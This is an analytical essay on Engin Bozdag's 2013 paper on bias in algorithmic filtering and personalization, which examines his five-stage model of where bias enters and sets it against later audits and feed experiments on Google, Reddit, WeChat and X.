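# Engin Bozdag's "Bias in algorithmic filtering and personalization" (2013)

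## The paper and the claims of neutrality it answered

*Bias in algorithmic filtering and personalization* (2013), by Engin Bozdag, is about how online services such as Google, Facebook and Twitter decide what their users see. Bozdag, then at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, published it in June 2013 in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Its central claim is that these services are more than algorithms. People design the software and intervene while it runs, removing some items and demoting others, so replacing newspaper editors with software does not eliminate human bias. Personalization, which means selecting or ordering information for each user based on what the service knows about them, adds biases of its own and leaves some of the older ones in place. Bozdağ (2015) reprinted the paper as chapter 2 of *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, a Delft doctoral thesis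 that keeps the Turkish spelling of the name.

Bozdag had a moral reason for caring who filters information. Following Jeroen van den Hoven, who later supervised Bozdag's thesis, and Emma Rooksby, Bozdag treats information as a primary good, John Rawls's term for something everybody needs whatever their plans in life. People plan better when they know more of their options. A service that opens or closes access to information therefore affects how well its users can run their lives, and Bozdag concluded that building one is a political as well as a technical matter.

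### Editors, audiences and neutral platforms

Gatekeeping means deciding which information reaches an audience. Media scholars first studied it in newspaper editors and journalists. Nobody can read everything, so people leave part of the sorting to others, who then shape what the audience believes is happening in the world. The selection depends partly on the individual editor's experiences and attitudes, but scholars tended to give more weight to the organization, because newsrooms rely on routines to manage unpredictable events. Advertisers also influence the selection. A protest's chances of coverage depend on what the press is already focused on, regardless of the size of the crowd.

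When Bozdag wrote, gatekeeping theorists who studied the web focused mostly on journalists and on audiences, whose members could now pass news to one another. The media scholar Axel Bruns had recast the journalist as a "gatewatcher", someone who comments critically on topics the community has already picked. Theorists paid much less attention to the platforms in between. In Bozdag's account, Bruns (2011) described Twitter as a neutral space, run by a company outside journalism, where people could cover and curate news together, and he expected the result to draw on diverse sources. Dominic Lasorsa and colleagues (2012) also called such platforms neutral, and thought that journalists there could say virtually anything to anyone, free of many of the newsroom's norms. Paul Levinson had written in 1999 that the gates were disappearing.

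There were grounds for this view. A newspaper has a fixed number of pages and a small staff who fill them, whereas anyone could open a Twitter account and post. In *The Politics of Search* (2010), Granka, then a researcher at both Stanford and Google, recalled that many scholars had expected the web to lower the barriers to publishing and give more voices a hearing. Granka also pointed out that a news desk decides case by case, while a search engine applies one ranking rule to all queries, so normally nobody at the company chooses the top result for a particular search. Engines can also promote results that people click on often, which Granka likened to voting. Granka still held that somebody has to do some gatekeeping when there is so much material, but others could easily conclude from these points that the audience now does the editing.

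Claims of neutrality are weak because people write the rules that algorithms follow. Eric Goldman, an American legal scholar, had made this argument years before Bozdag. Goldman's essay *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, which began as a talk in December 2005 and was published in 2006, classed search engines as media companies that shape what their users find. In the version InformIT carried, Goldman wrote that automation gives them a "veneer of objectivity and credibility", although staff choose and weight the ranking factors, inspect the results, and sometimes adjust them by hand. Bozdag's paper repeats the point about appearances in almost the same words. Half of its central claim, that people influence automated filtering, was therefore already in the literature on search. Bozdag extended it to social networks and presented it to gatekeeping theorists, who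 still largely treated platforms as neutral.

### What counts as bias

Bozdag's argument that platforms are not neutral uses the definition of bias in Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article "Bias in Computer Systems". They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A random glitch that denies one applicant a loan does not meet this definition because it is not systematic. A program that turns down people who cannot repay may not meet it either, because it may be systematic without being unfair.

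Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin:

- Pre-existing bias is there in society before anyone writes code. A lending program might mark down applicants from a poor district because the bankers who advised its designers had always done so.
- Technical bias comes from the limits or design of the software. A booking screen with room for ten flights, sorted by airline name, hides carriers late in the alphabet even if nobody wished them ill. A search engine that indexes only part of the web does much the same to the sites it misses.
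- Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or their circumstances no longer match what the designers assumed. Bozdag thought online services especially exposed to it, because a service built with one population in mind may end up with users all over the world who hold different values.

Goldman used the word "bias" more loosely. In the InformIT text, search engine bias is whatever results when editorial choices systematically favour some types of content over others, whether or not they do so unfairly. Every ranking is biased in that sense, so Goldman could call bias "both necessary and desirable" without contradiction. Goldman and Bozdag therefore disagree partly about what the word means. Bozdag quotes the stricter definition but does not always keep to it. Bozdag lists many ways in which software favours one item over another, such as new posts over old ones, but seldom argues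 that a given case is unfair, or says to whom.

### How a service personalizes

A service that personalizes collects data about the user, turns the data into a profile, and applies the profile, for example to order a news feed or a page of search results. In explicit personalization, users state their preferences by choosing topics, rating items or filling in their age and country. They know that the filter is there and can change it. But filling in forms takes effort, some people decline for privacy reasons, others describe their interests badly, and a profile becomes outdated if nobody updates it. Implicit personalization infers preferences from behaviour such as clicks, past queries and time spent reading. It requires no effort from the user, and the profile updates automatically. Its drawback, as Bozdag notes from the technical literature, is that behaviour mostly yields positive evidence.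 A click suggests interest, but the lack of a click might mean either that the user disliked the item or that they never looked at it.

Once software has a user's profile, it can pick items by content-based filtering, which compares descriptions of new items with what the user chose before, so a reader of mystery novels gets more mystery novels. Collaborative filtering relies on other users instead. If two users have given similar ratings to the same thirty films, the system computes the correlation between their ratings, treats them as having similar tastes, and recommends to one a film that only the other has seen and liked. It needs no information about the film itself. Bozdag classed EdgeRank, the formula that then ordered Facebook's news feed, as collaborative filtering, though it fits that category only loosely. As far as outsiders could tell, EdgeRank weighed how close two users were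 and how recent a post was, rather than whether their tastes matched.

Recommender systems of this sort date from the 1990s. Search engines developed separately and traditionally gave everyone the same results for the same query. Bozdag attributed the merging of the two technologies to cheap computing power and better algorithms. He thought social networks had made filtering matter more, because a service could now filter by whom a user knows. Facebook's filtering also affected both what users saw and who saw their posts. If two friends seldom interacted, the software might drop everything one of them posted from the other's feed without either finding out. This is a fairly direct objection to Lasorsa and colleagues, because even if a journalist on such a platform may be free to write anything, the ranking software still affects who receives it.

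### Three arguments about personalized filters

Goldman welcomed personalization. Goldman's main concern about search was a "winner-take-all" effect, in which the site at the top of the results gains far more than those below it. If everyone sees the same ranking, each query has one winner. Ranking rules count popularity, so the winner tends to be a site that is already popular, an advantage the literature calls popularity bias. MediaPost, an advertising trade site, summed up Goldman's view of the engines as beholden to "majority interests". Goldman predicted that personalized search would make the problem moot. When each user sees a different order, different sites can come first for the same query, and a small site can reach the top for the minority of users it suits. In Bozdag's account of the argument, popularity then counts for less in the ranking.

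In December 2009, CircleID (2009) carried a post on Google's decision to personalize everyone's search results, after years of offering customized search to signed-in users. The writer wondered how anybody could now know what search looked like to other people. Goldman (2011), in *“Revisiting Search Engine Bias” Article Now Online*, restated a partial answer to such worries, which was that competition restrains search engines. People who get irrelevant results soon lose confidence in a search engine, so an engine that serves its own interests at their expense risks losing them. But Goldman conceded that this does not fully address the concern that users don't know which results they are missing, which makes it hard for them to punish a search engine for the omission.

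Cass Sunstein, another American legal scholar, had worried about filters that people choose for themselves. According to Bozdag, Sunstein argued in his book *Republic.com* that democracy works best when citizens hold accurate beliefs, and that to form such beliefs they must encounter information that contradicts what they already think. Explicit personalization lets people screen out that information and gather in groups that already agree with them. Sunstein expected discussion within these groups to make their members' views more extreme.

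Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) moved the worry to implicit personalization. The "filter bubble" of the title is the narrowed view of the world that results when software silently hides what it predicts a user will not want. Even users who deliberately befriend people across the political divide may find that those friends' posts have stopped appearing. In a passage that Bozdağ quotes in the thesis, Pariser called the result "a kind of invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas". There was a psychological side to the argument too. People have an aspirational self that wants variety and a current self that wants something easy to read, and Pariser feared that the filters would edit out the first. Sunstein's readers at least know that they have set a filter and could take it off, whereas Pariser's may have no idea that there is one. (Researchers began looking for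 actual bubbles only after the book came out.)

Bozdag thought all three had left something out. Goldman judged a ranking by its relevance to the user, but Bozdag objected that designing for relevance alone creates problems of its own. Reordering results for each user also does not bring back a site that the index never included or that an employee removed. In Bozdag's view, Sunstein and Pariser had described a danger without identifying the processes and factors behind particular biases, and had not connected it to the research on gatekeeping or on search engines. These complaints seem fair. But Bozdag overstated the case in claiming that earlier studies of search engine bias dealt only with popularity, since the paper itself cites work on which sites the engines fail to cover, and Goldman had discussed manual intervention at some length.

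### The paper's method

The paper combines earlier research on newsrooms, search engines and recommender systems with cases reported by journalists, bloggers and the companies themselves into a descriptive model of the points at which bias can enter. Bozdag did not measure any platform. The model was meant partly to calm a dispute by giving both sides a list of possible sources of bias to refer to. By 2011 Google's commercial rivals were among its loudest accusers, and Bozdag quotes Goldman's complaint that it was hard to tell legitimate argument from "economic rent-seeking". The evidence for the model is uneven. Google had admitted to demoting some websites by hand, which is about as strong as such evidence gets, but much of what the paper reports about Facebook's ranking comes from technology blogs describing a formula that the company kept secret.

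The paper's only original observation is three screenshots of Google results for the same keyword, from a logged-in user in the Netherlands, an anonymous user in the Netherlands and a logged-in user in the United States. The results differ, but the American screenshot comes from a different person as well as a different country, so a reader cannot tell how much of that difference is due to the user's history and how much to localization. Three screenshots also can't show how often results diverge or whether anyone missed something that mattered. Bozdag concluded only that Google's results "can differ" and that finding the extent of any echo chambers would take extensive empirical research. Most of the paper collects documented exceptions to platform neutrality, which are still a reasonable reply to someone who holds that platforms are neutral as a rule.

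## The model: where bias enters between source and screen

Bozdag arranged these exceptions along the path an item takes from its source to a user's screen. The service collects items, and its software selects and orders them. Employees remove or restore some items, a personalization algorithm tailors the rest to the user, and the page layout affects what the user notices. An item can drop out or become less prominent at any of these five stages.

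### Source selection

A service can only show what it has collected. A search engine collects web pages with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds into an index. A social network collects what its users post. Neither can collect material that nobody has digitized.

Google said in 2008 that it did not index all of the web's trillion pages, because some were near-copies of others and it judged some useless to searchers. Bozdag adds that a page may also be missing because the site's design prevents the crawler from reading it, the site's owner blocks the crawler, or the search engine excludes the site on suspicion that it is illegal. Rival companies can also limit what a search engine indexes. Google, for example, could not index every page on Facebook or Twitter.

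Bozdag calls the combined result coverage bias, which is a technical bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme. He does not separate the situations that produce it, though some give more reason for complaint than others. An owner who blocks the crawler has no complaint, and few people lose anything when an engine skips a duplicate. The owner of a small site whose pages Google considered useless has a stronger complaint, particularly if the owner never learns why nobody finds the site.

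### Selection and prioritization

Software does the ranking, but its designers choose which factors to include and how much each one counts. Popularity is the best-known factor. According to reports Bozdag collected, Facebook ranked photos and videos above links and plain status updates, and counted a comment as worth four "likes". Two studies from 2011 found that Google and Bing ranked their own content first where no other engine did. Google reportedly favoured domain names that had existed for years, while a Facebook post counted for less as it got older. The technology required neither preference, so people must have chosen both.

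Bozdag gives the most attention at this stage to Twitter's list of trending topics. Twitter's rule favoured novelty over volume, although the list appeared to show what people in a given place were discussing most. A topic had to be new and growing quickly, and the longer it stayed on the list, the faster it had to grow to remain there. In 2011 #OccupyWallStreet, the hashtag of the protest movement against economic inequality, was trending around the world but missing from the US list, which included #IcantRespectYouIf. Bozdag's explanation is that the protest had already trended in the United States, and few new people there were still joining the conversation. On this explanation, the hashtag could be missing without anyone at Twitter disliking the protesters.

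This may have been unfair to them. Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar whom Bozdag cites, thought that such a rule fosters a public more attuned to viral memes than to slow-building political movements, which would put those movements at a disadvantage. But Twitter applied the same rule to every topic, and the movement had already appeared on the US list.

### The human operator

Human operators work for a service and remove, demote, promote or restore items while the system is running. Bozdag compares them to journalists. Both have rules to follow, whether newsroom routines or the service's guidelines, but individuals apply the same rule differently and bring their own values to it. The claim that these services are more than algorithms depends heavily on this stage.

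Bozdag reports only that Google removed the Dutch newspaper Trouw's whole domain from its index for violating company policy. Matt Cutts, who headed Google's team against web spam, gave the company's side in the blog post *Communication in other languages*. He wrote that the newspaper's pages contained more than sixty keywords, as well as links, in blocks visible to a search engine but not to readers. Google's guidelines forbade hidden text. The company scheduled the site for removal for at least 30 days and restored it once the newspaper had removed the hidden material. Google had also emailed a warning in Dutch, but Cutts later added that the addresses did not exist, so Trouw could not have received it.

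These details show Google taking a leading newspaper out of its index on its own authority and without effective notice. About two years earlier, in 2004, Google had assured site owners that it stopped indexing their pages only at their own request or where the law required it. But Trouw had broken a published rule, which Cutts reasonably defended on the grounds that hidden keywords are unfair to competitors who don't use them. Cutts also does not say whether a person or a program spotted the text. The case is therefore good evidence of company policy at work but rather weak evidence of an employee's personal judgment.

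According to The Register's *Google contradicts own counsel in face of antitrust probe* (2011), Cutts told a conference that Google had no global whitelist but kept "exception lists", which exempt particular sites from particular ranking algorithms if the company thinks an algorithm has wrongly demoted them. A year earlier, Google's European counsel had told reporters that the company did not whitelist or blacklist anyone, and as recently as December 2010 a spokesman had denied that whitelists existed. The Register was relaying another site's report of the conference, but the admission came from the official responsible.

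The same article describes the case of Foundem, a British price-comparison service that all but vanished from Google's results in 2006, after a new algorithm demoted specialized search engines. Some similar services kept their places, apparently because Google had exempted them. Foundem appealed repeatedly, unaware that Google considered appeals only from sites that its staff had demoted by hand. Its chief executive, Shivaun Raff, accepted that any search engine needs manual corrections, but objected that Google penalized some services and made others immune. This objection comes close to Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias, because it is about Google treating similar sites differently without explanation. However, the account comes from Foundem, which had a complaint before the European Commission at the time.

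In 2011, Facebook removed a photo of two men kissing from a user's page for violating its terms of service. Bozdag lists this alongside claims that Facebook rejected advertisements for a gay audience even though they contained no nudity, and that it labelled links to a political activism site as spam. In other cases, Facebook took down pages as offensive and later reinstated them. Its spokesman blamed the human reviewer for some of these removals but did not reveal what counts as offensive. Blaming the reviewer supports Bozdag's argument more than the photo does, because it amounts to admitting that reviewers influence what is removed. To show that removing the photo was unfair discrimination, one would want to know whether Facebook left up comparable photos of a man and a woman kissing.

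### The inputs to personalization

Bozdag divides the personalization stage by the kind of information the software uses, starting with the user's history and stated preferences. People describe their own interests badly. In a 2009 study by Lavie and colleagues, some participants said they had no interest in politics, but they were thinking of local politics and later showed an interest in international news. A filter based on their stated preferences would have hidden stories they wanted. Software that uses clicks avoids this mistake, but then Pariser's worry applies, since people often click on just what is easy to read.

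Location helps with some searches and is irrelevant to others. When looking for a restaurant, Bozdag would want to see pizzerias in Rotterdam, not New York. But someone who wants advice on repairing a computer can use a forum from anywhere, as long as they can read the language. Bozdag thought most systems ignored this difference and might therefore favour local material even when it was worse.

Personal contacts were a newer input. The music service Spotify required a Facebook account and showed users what their friends had listened to. In 2012 Google introduced "Search plus Your World", which drew on a user's contacts in its own social network, so a search for a new car might return a picture of a friend's car. The idea has some support in sociology, since people get much of their information from family, friends and colleagues. Bozdag notes that such groups also tend to develop a common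 view. He also points out that a user might trust a friend's judgment on football but not on international politics, whereas most services showed either everything a contact published or nothing.

Advertisers can use the profile that a service builds for filtering. On Facebook, an advertiser could target single men aged 24 to 30 who lived within 50 miles of San Francisco, were interested in women, liked skiing, had graduated from Harvard and worked at Apple. Bozdag argues that services that depend on advertising face the same pressure as newspapers, which sometimes drop or alter stories to please sponsors. The paper's cases show advertisers choosing who sees their advertisements, but none shows an advertiser changing the order of ordinary search results or posts.

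The remaining input is the audience, whose clicks, votes and "likes" services use to measure popularity. Google did not yet use votes from its "+1" button to personalize results, so Bozdag's main example is Reddit, where users submit links and vote them up or down. Reddit is a slightly odd example of personalization. Users choose which topics to follow, but votes rank the posts in each topic, which can bring back popularity bias.

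### A worked example: Reddit's old ranking rule

Reddit's rule is the one formula in the paper that an outsider can check with a calculator. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets it out. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it is:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (posting time in seconds ÷ 45,000)

Coderwall, a site for programmers, reproduced Reddit's code with the same logarithm and divisor. The software counts posting time from a fixed date, so newer posts start with higher scores, and a post's score does not fall as it ages. The logarithm rises by 1 when net votes increase tenfold, and dividing the posting time by 45,000 seconds adds 1 for every 12.5 hours. A post therefore needs ten times as many net votes to keep level with one submitted 12.5 hours later.

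Bozdag wrote that the first 10 upvotes count as much as the next 100, so that, for example, a story with 10 upvotes and one with 50 will rank similarly. The first claim is a programmers' rule of thumb, which also appears as a comment in code adapted from Reddit's and hosted by Blender, an open-source graphics project. The example doesn't follow from it. The logarithm of 50 is about 1.699 and the logarithm of 10 is 1, and the difference, 0.699, multiplied by 12.5 hours is about 8.7 hours. If two stories are submitted at the same moment, the one with 50 net votes therefore ranks well ahead. The one with 10 could match it only if it had been submitted about 8.7 hours later. That is a long time on Reddit, where most front-page posts were less than 12 hours old, according to Olson's *The window of virality on Reddit* (2014).

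The flattening Bozdag had in mind does occur, but at higher scores. A post with 4,000 net votes leads one with 3,000 by only about 1.6 hours, and those thousand votes count for much less than forty votes at lower scores.

Bozdag's other point about Reddit, that a good story submitted outside peak hours will struggle, holds up better. Under the formula, a post submitted eight hours before most readers come online needs about 4.4 times as many net votes (10 raised to the power 8 ÷ 12.5) to rank equally with one submitted when they arrive. If most of the readers are American, people who post during the daytime in distant time zones face this disadvantage every day. It is systematic and affects an identifiable group, though one could reply that they are free to post later.

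Bozdag also says that controversial stories rank low, which is true if upvotes and downvotes nearly cancel out. But the formula uses only the difference between them, so a story with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes ranks above one with 90 upvotes and no downvotes if both were posted at the same time. Miller thought this was a flaw and proposed taking the proportion of positive votes into account.

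The rule described above dates from around 2013. Social media companies now generally don't disclose such algorithms, so *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) audits Reddit's r/popular feed from the outside to try to work out which factors influence the ranking.

### Presentation

An item that has passed every earlier stage may still go unread because of where or how it appears. In a 2007 study of search results by Joachims and Radlinski, users did not look below the third result for more than half of the queries. Yue and colleagues (2010) found that results drew more clicks when the title and abstract were in bold, and that people tended to click on the top and bottom results of a page. The page's designers decide how items are presented, usually for all users.

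The evidence for this stage is better than for most others because it comes from studies of how people behave rather than news reports. This behavior also makes the earlier stages matter more. If hardly anyone looks past third place, a ranking rule that moves a site from second to sixth has nearly the same effect as removing it. The move may also have a further effect over time, because services learn from clicks and a result nobody sees gets none.

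### Influence from outside the service

Some of the biases in the model begin with people who neither work for the service nor use it in the ordinary way. Bozdag mentions them in scattered places, so readers can easily miss how many there are.

Some website owners try to fool the software with "black-hat" search engine optimization, meaning methods of raising a site's position that Google regards as cheating. Google considered Trouw's hidden keywords an example, and the case shows that manipulating the ranking can get a site removed from the index. On Facebook, marketing companies created fake users and sold "likes", using software that clicked the button automatically and could get past Facebook's security. If a service recommends whatever is popular in a region, bought votes there will change what real people see. Marketers also targeted Reddit, where even a story that missed the front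 page could bring traffic to a client's site.

Advertisers don't need such tricks, because the service sells them access to its profiles. Governments and copyright holders go directly to the operators to have material removed. A court in Delhi ordered 22 sites, including Facebook and Google, to remove any "anti-religious" or "anti-social" material and report back on what they had done. Google published a list of the removal requests it received from governments around the world. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a service from liability for its users' copyright infringement if it removes the material after a complaint. Bozdag cites one complaint from Scientology about material in Google Groups. The law makes complying safer for a company than refusing, so a weak complaint may succeed. When a service removes material for one of these reasons, its operator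 may have exercised very little judgment, and blaming the service's own bias would be misleading.

### How far the cases support the model

Bozdag hoped the model would help designers and policymakers foresee the situations in which people will use a service and work out scenarios where bias could arise. One good case per stage may be enough for this. An engineer who knows about the Trouw case can ask what happens when a removal notice goes to a dead address, even without knowing how often that happens.

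The cases are much less useful to policymakers who also have to decide which problems deserve attention. They show that a bias can occur, but not how often or how strongly. Bozdag doesn't say how many sites were on Google's exception lists, or what share of Facebook's removals were mistakes. Journalists and bloggers also tend to write about striking incidents, so their reports probably include too many blunders and too few of the dull, constant effects of ordinary ranking factors. Some of the reports are also thin, and the claim that a comment was worth four "likes" rests on one web article. Outsiders could inspect Reddit's code, and the paper's example from it turned out to be wrong, but they could not check bloggers' claims about Facebook in the same way.

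Another weakness is that Bozdag uses "bias" loosely, since many of the factors are simply selection rules. Every service has to put its posts in some order, and newest first or nearest first is not obviously unjust. To count such a rule as bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, one has to show who loses by it, that they lose regularly, and why they were entitled to better. Foundem made this kind of argument, and someone could probably make one for Reddit users disadvantaged by their time zone.

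The stages also overlap more than the model suggests. People choose the ranking factors as well as working as operators, so human judgment enters at more than one stage. Facebook's EdgeRank combined closeness between users with recency, which makes it hard to separate prioritization from personalization. Popularity enters both as a general ranking factor and through audience votes. The overlap does little harm if one uses the model as a checklist. But the model can't show whether personalization removes more popularity bias than it adds, which was the main disagreement between Goldman and Bozdag. To find out, researchers would have to compare personalized and unpersonalized results on a working service.

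## What measurements of working platforms have found

When Bozdag wrote, Facebook had run one of the few experiments on how information spreads through a working social network. In a 2012 study, Eytan Bakshy and colleagues at Facebook manipulated the news feeds of 253 million users. They found that people were more likely to read and pass on what came from close contacts, but that most of the information they received came from people they seldom interacted with. These "weak ties" were also more likely to share something new. The result suggested that social networks might broaden what people see, whereas Pariser feared that personalization would narrow it.

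Bozdag objected that new information need not express a different viewpoint. A former neighbour's cat video and a vegetarian friend's recipe are both new to the user, but neither challenges anybody's politics. People may also ignore challenging posts they see, or avoid material that their contacts would find distasteful. Facebook's software might hide weak ties, because its ranking depended partly on how often two users interacted. He also objected that nobody outside Facebook could repeat the experiment.

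The objection about viewpoints is the strongest of these, because a larger sample can't fix it. The objection about ranking is weaker. If most of what people received already came from weak ties, the software can't have been hiding them wholesale. Outsiders have since partly answered the last objection by re-ranking feeds inside the user's own browser. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit between July and October 2024, still far fewer than 253 million people, and tested five ranking algorithms of their own through a browser extension.

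### Audits of Google and Reddit

In an algorithm audit, researchers query a system repeatedly and infer from the results how it works. Poudel, Ding and colleagues audited which social media posts Google surfaces in *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025). They had nearly everything posted on Reddit in January 2023 and on Twitter during 24 hours in September 2022. They searched Google for 1,000 keywords, limiting each search to one of the two sites and to the same dates. The results included posts from 35,094 of Reddit's 336,949 communities (subreddits) and posts with 21,920 of about 3 million Twitter hashtags.

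Those shares are low partly because searches for a thousand keywords can't find everything, so the pattern of what was missing is more informative. Busier subreddits appeared more often, as expected from popularity bias, but activity accounted for only about 42% of the variation on Reddit and 21% on Twitter. Pornography, cryptocurrency and politics appeared less often than in the full data, and gaming appeared more often. A hashtag about Mahsa Amini, an Iranian woman who had refused to wear a headscarf and died in suspicious circumstances days earlier, was also comparatively hard to find.

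Poudel and colleagues call these differences biases, by which they mean any departures from the full data. Some are easy to defend. Only members can see a private subreddit, for example, so its absence from Google is unfair to nobody. The missing political material is more troubling, but the comparison can't show whether the index, the ranking or a moderation policy kept it out. The comparison therefore supports Bozdag's claims about source selection and ranking together, but doesn't separate the two. It also didn't compare users, so it has no bearing on personalization.

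Jackie Chan and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 for *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, and analysed a random 10,000 of them. Other things being equal, a post with twice as many comments as another had about 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and a post with twice as many recent votes had 161% higher odds. Reddit's formula in Bozdag's time ignored comments, so if the association with comments reflects the ranking rule, people at Reddit have since decided to count them.

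One of the audit's results looks wrong: doubling a post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) was associated with roughly half the odds of staying in the top 50. Chan and colleagues suspect a factor they did not measure, which is a reason for caution about their other figures too. They also found that comments arrived more slowly the lower a post ranked, with a sharp drop below rank 80. This fits Bozdag's point about presentation, but the posts' positions were not randomized, and those near the top may have been more interesting. Everyone sees the same r/popular feed, so this audit doesn't test personalization either.

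Bozdag's three screenshots had raised the question of how much Google's results differ between users. Aniko Hannak and colleagues published a measurement of this in 2013, but it is too old to describe Google in 2026. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) later reviewed 176 audits of online platforms in *WEIRD Audits?* and found that researchers had concentrated on a few platforms, on Western countries, especially the United States, and on material in English. This limits how far the findings can be generalized. As they point out, the same algorithm can give quite different results in another country because it has different material to choose from.

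### Software against friends

The closest follow-up to Facebook's experiment comes from China. In *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), Huang, Ji and Lin randomly divided 2.14 million users of the messaging and social media app WeChat into three groups for two weeks in January 2022. One group received articles that software picked for them, another received articles that their contacts shared, with the contacts' names attached, and the third received shared articles without the names. WeChat's staff sort articles under 60 topic tags, such as education and religion. An article counted as novel if the user had opened nothing with the same tag in the previous month.

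The chance that an article on the screen dealt with a new topic was 1.31% higher for users who got articles shared by friends, without the friends' names, than for those who got the software's picks. Among the articles people opened, however, the chance that the topic was new was 2.82% higher with the software's picks. Users generally avoided new topics, and their odds of opening an article were about half as high if its topic was new to them. The software reduced this avoidance more than showing a friend's name did.

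This is awkward for Pariser. Compared with sharing by friends, personalization narrowed what people saw but slightly widened what they read. It also bears out Bozdag's warning that people may not consume what a service puts in front of them. Bozdag's term for the variety of information people actually consume is exposure diversity, and on that measure the software did better. (Confusingly, Huang and colleagues use "exposure" for whatever appears on the screen.)

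The differences are tiny, though, and two of Bozdag's objections to the Facebook experiment also apply here. An article on a new topic may still confirm what its reader already believes. Outsiders also can't easily check the result, because a non-disclosure agreement restricts the data and two of the three authors list an affiliation with WeChat's owner, Tencent.

### Personalized feeds against chronological ones

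An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, addresses the question of viewpoint more directly. In 2023 X let users choose between a personalized feed, which added posts from accounts they did not follow, and a chronological one, which listed posts from the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. The main sample was 4,965 people, some of whom also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

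Their data bear on Goldman's prediction that personalization would make popularity bias moot. On X, the median post in the personalized feed had 933 likes, against 40 in the chronological feed. Goldman was writing about search engines, and part of the gap must come from age, since the chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had little time to collect likes. But a gap this wide is hard to reconcile with the prediction. A model in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) gives a compatible result, in which users without the algorithm engage less overall but spread their engagement more evenly over the accounts they follow.

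The personalized feed showed Democrats more from the other side than the chronological feed did, with conservative posts making up 9.3% of political content rather than 5.4%. Republicans and independents, whom the researchers grouped together, also got slightly more conservative content, 54.2% against 52.4%. The feed shifted in the same direction for both groups, whereas a filter bubble should shift it towards each user's existing views. Posts from political activists were an exception, because the software promoted activists on the user's own side more strongly. It also reduced posts from news organizations from about 27% of the feed to 11%.

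The tilt had some effect on opinions. Users who switched from the chronological to the personalized feed became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the personalized to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

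Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the asymmetry. Users who tried the personalized feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they later turned the algorithm off. The explanation is plausible, but only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those users had chosen it themselves and may differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

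If the explanation is right, it changes how to interpret an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and detected no effect on their political attitudes. The ranking algorithms may already have had effects that turning them off did not undo. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) also points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through algorithmic recommendations and shared. The same paper describes Meta's default ranking as tending to show people more ideologically aligned content, a kind of narrowing that Democrats on X did not experience.

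### What people want and what they click on

Bozdag argued against relying on stated preferences on the grounds that people describe their interests badly. One way to examine this is to ask people about particular posts, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Each participant rated the top ten tweets from their personalized timeline and the ten newest from accounts they followed, with the two sets mixed together.

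The personalized tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary) and more partisan by 0.24. Overall, participants wanted the personalized tweets very slightly more, by 0.06. Among political tweets, however, they wanted the personalized ones less, by 0.18, even though Twitter's software chose them using preferences inferred from behaviour.

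Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's own answers. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Here, people's stated preferences narrowed their view more than the preferences the software inferred, which is closer to Sunstein's worry than to Pariser's. But twenty tweets is a very small pool, and the software had already picked half of them for engagement. People might accept polite posts from their opponents if there were more to choose from.

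Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, examined this mismatch more closely in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In surveys in October and December 2024, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Every participant engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin. However, the researchers had excluded four people who showed no such gap, so we can't infer from this result how common the gap is.

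It also isn't obvious which of the two measures is mistaken. In the study Bozdag cited, what people read showed that they had described themselves inaccurately. Some of Kim's participants thought their behaviour misrepresented them, including one who had liked a conspiracy post and then received many similar ones. Inaccurate self-descriptions are a reason to infer preferences from clicks, while misleading behaviour is a reason to ask people what they prefer. Bozdag's claim still holds, but a service can't avoid the problem by watching what people do.

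Kim and colleagues also had each participant build a news feed for an imaginary young person from 15 posts. These feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as a feed ranked by engagement did, whereas re-ranking by stated preference on Twitter had removed political opponents' posts. The results probably differ because Kim's participants were designing a good feed for somebody else from a deliberately balanced set of posts. People may recommend more variety to others than they would choose for themselves.

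### Code, rulings and human operators

None of these audits and experiments observed an employee promoting or removing anything, and researchers who see only a feed can't tell a manual decision from an automatic one. Somebody might have arranged X's conservative tilt, as Elon Musk owned the company by 2023, but software that predicts engagement could also produce such a tilt without anyone intending it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, under different owners, already favoured right-wing content.

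Published code is better evidence about the designers. Twitter released its source code in 2023, and Milli and colleagues say the ranking model of that April predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Someone had to choose those ten, which supports the part of Bozdag's claim about design. The list does not show what staff do by hand, and a company can change its code without telling anyone.

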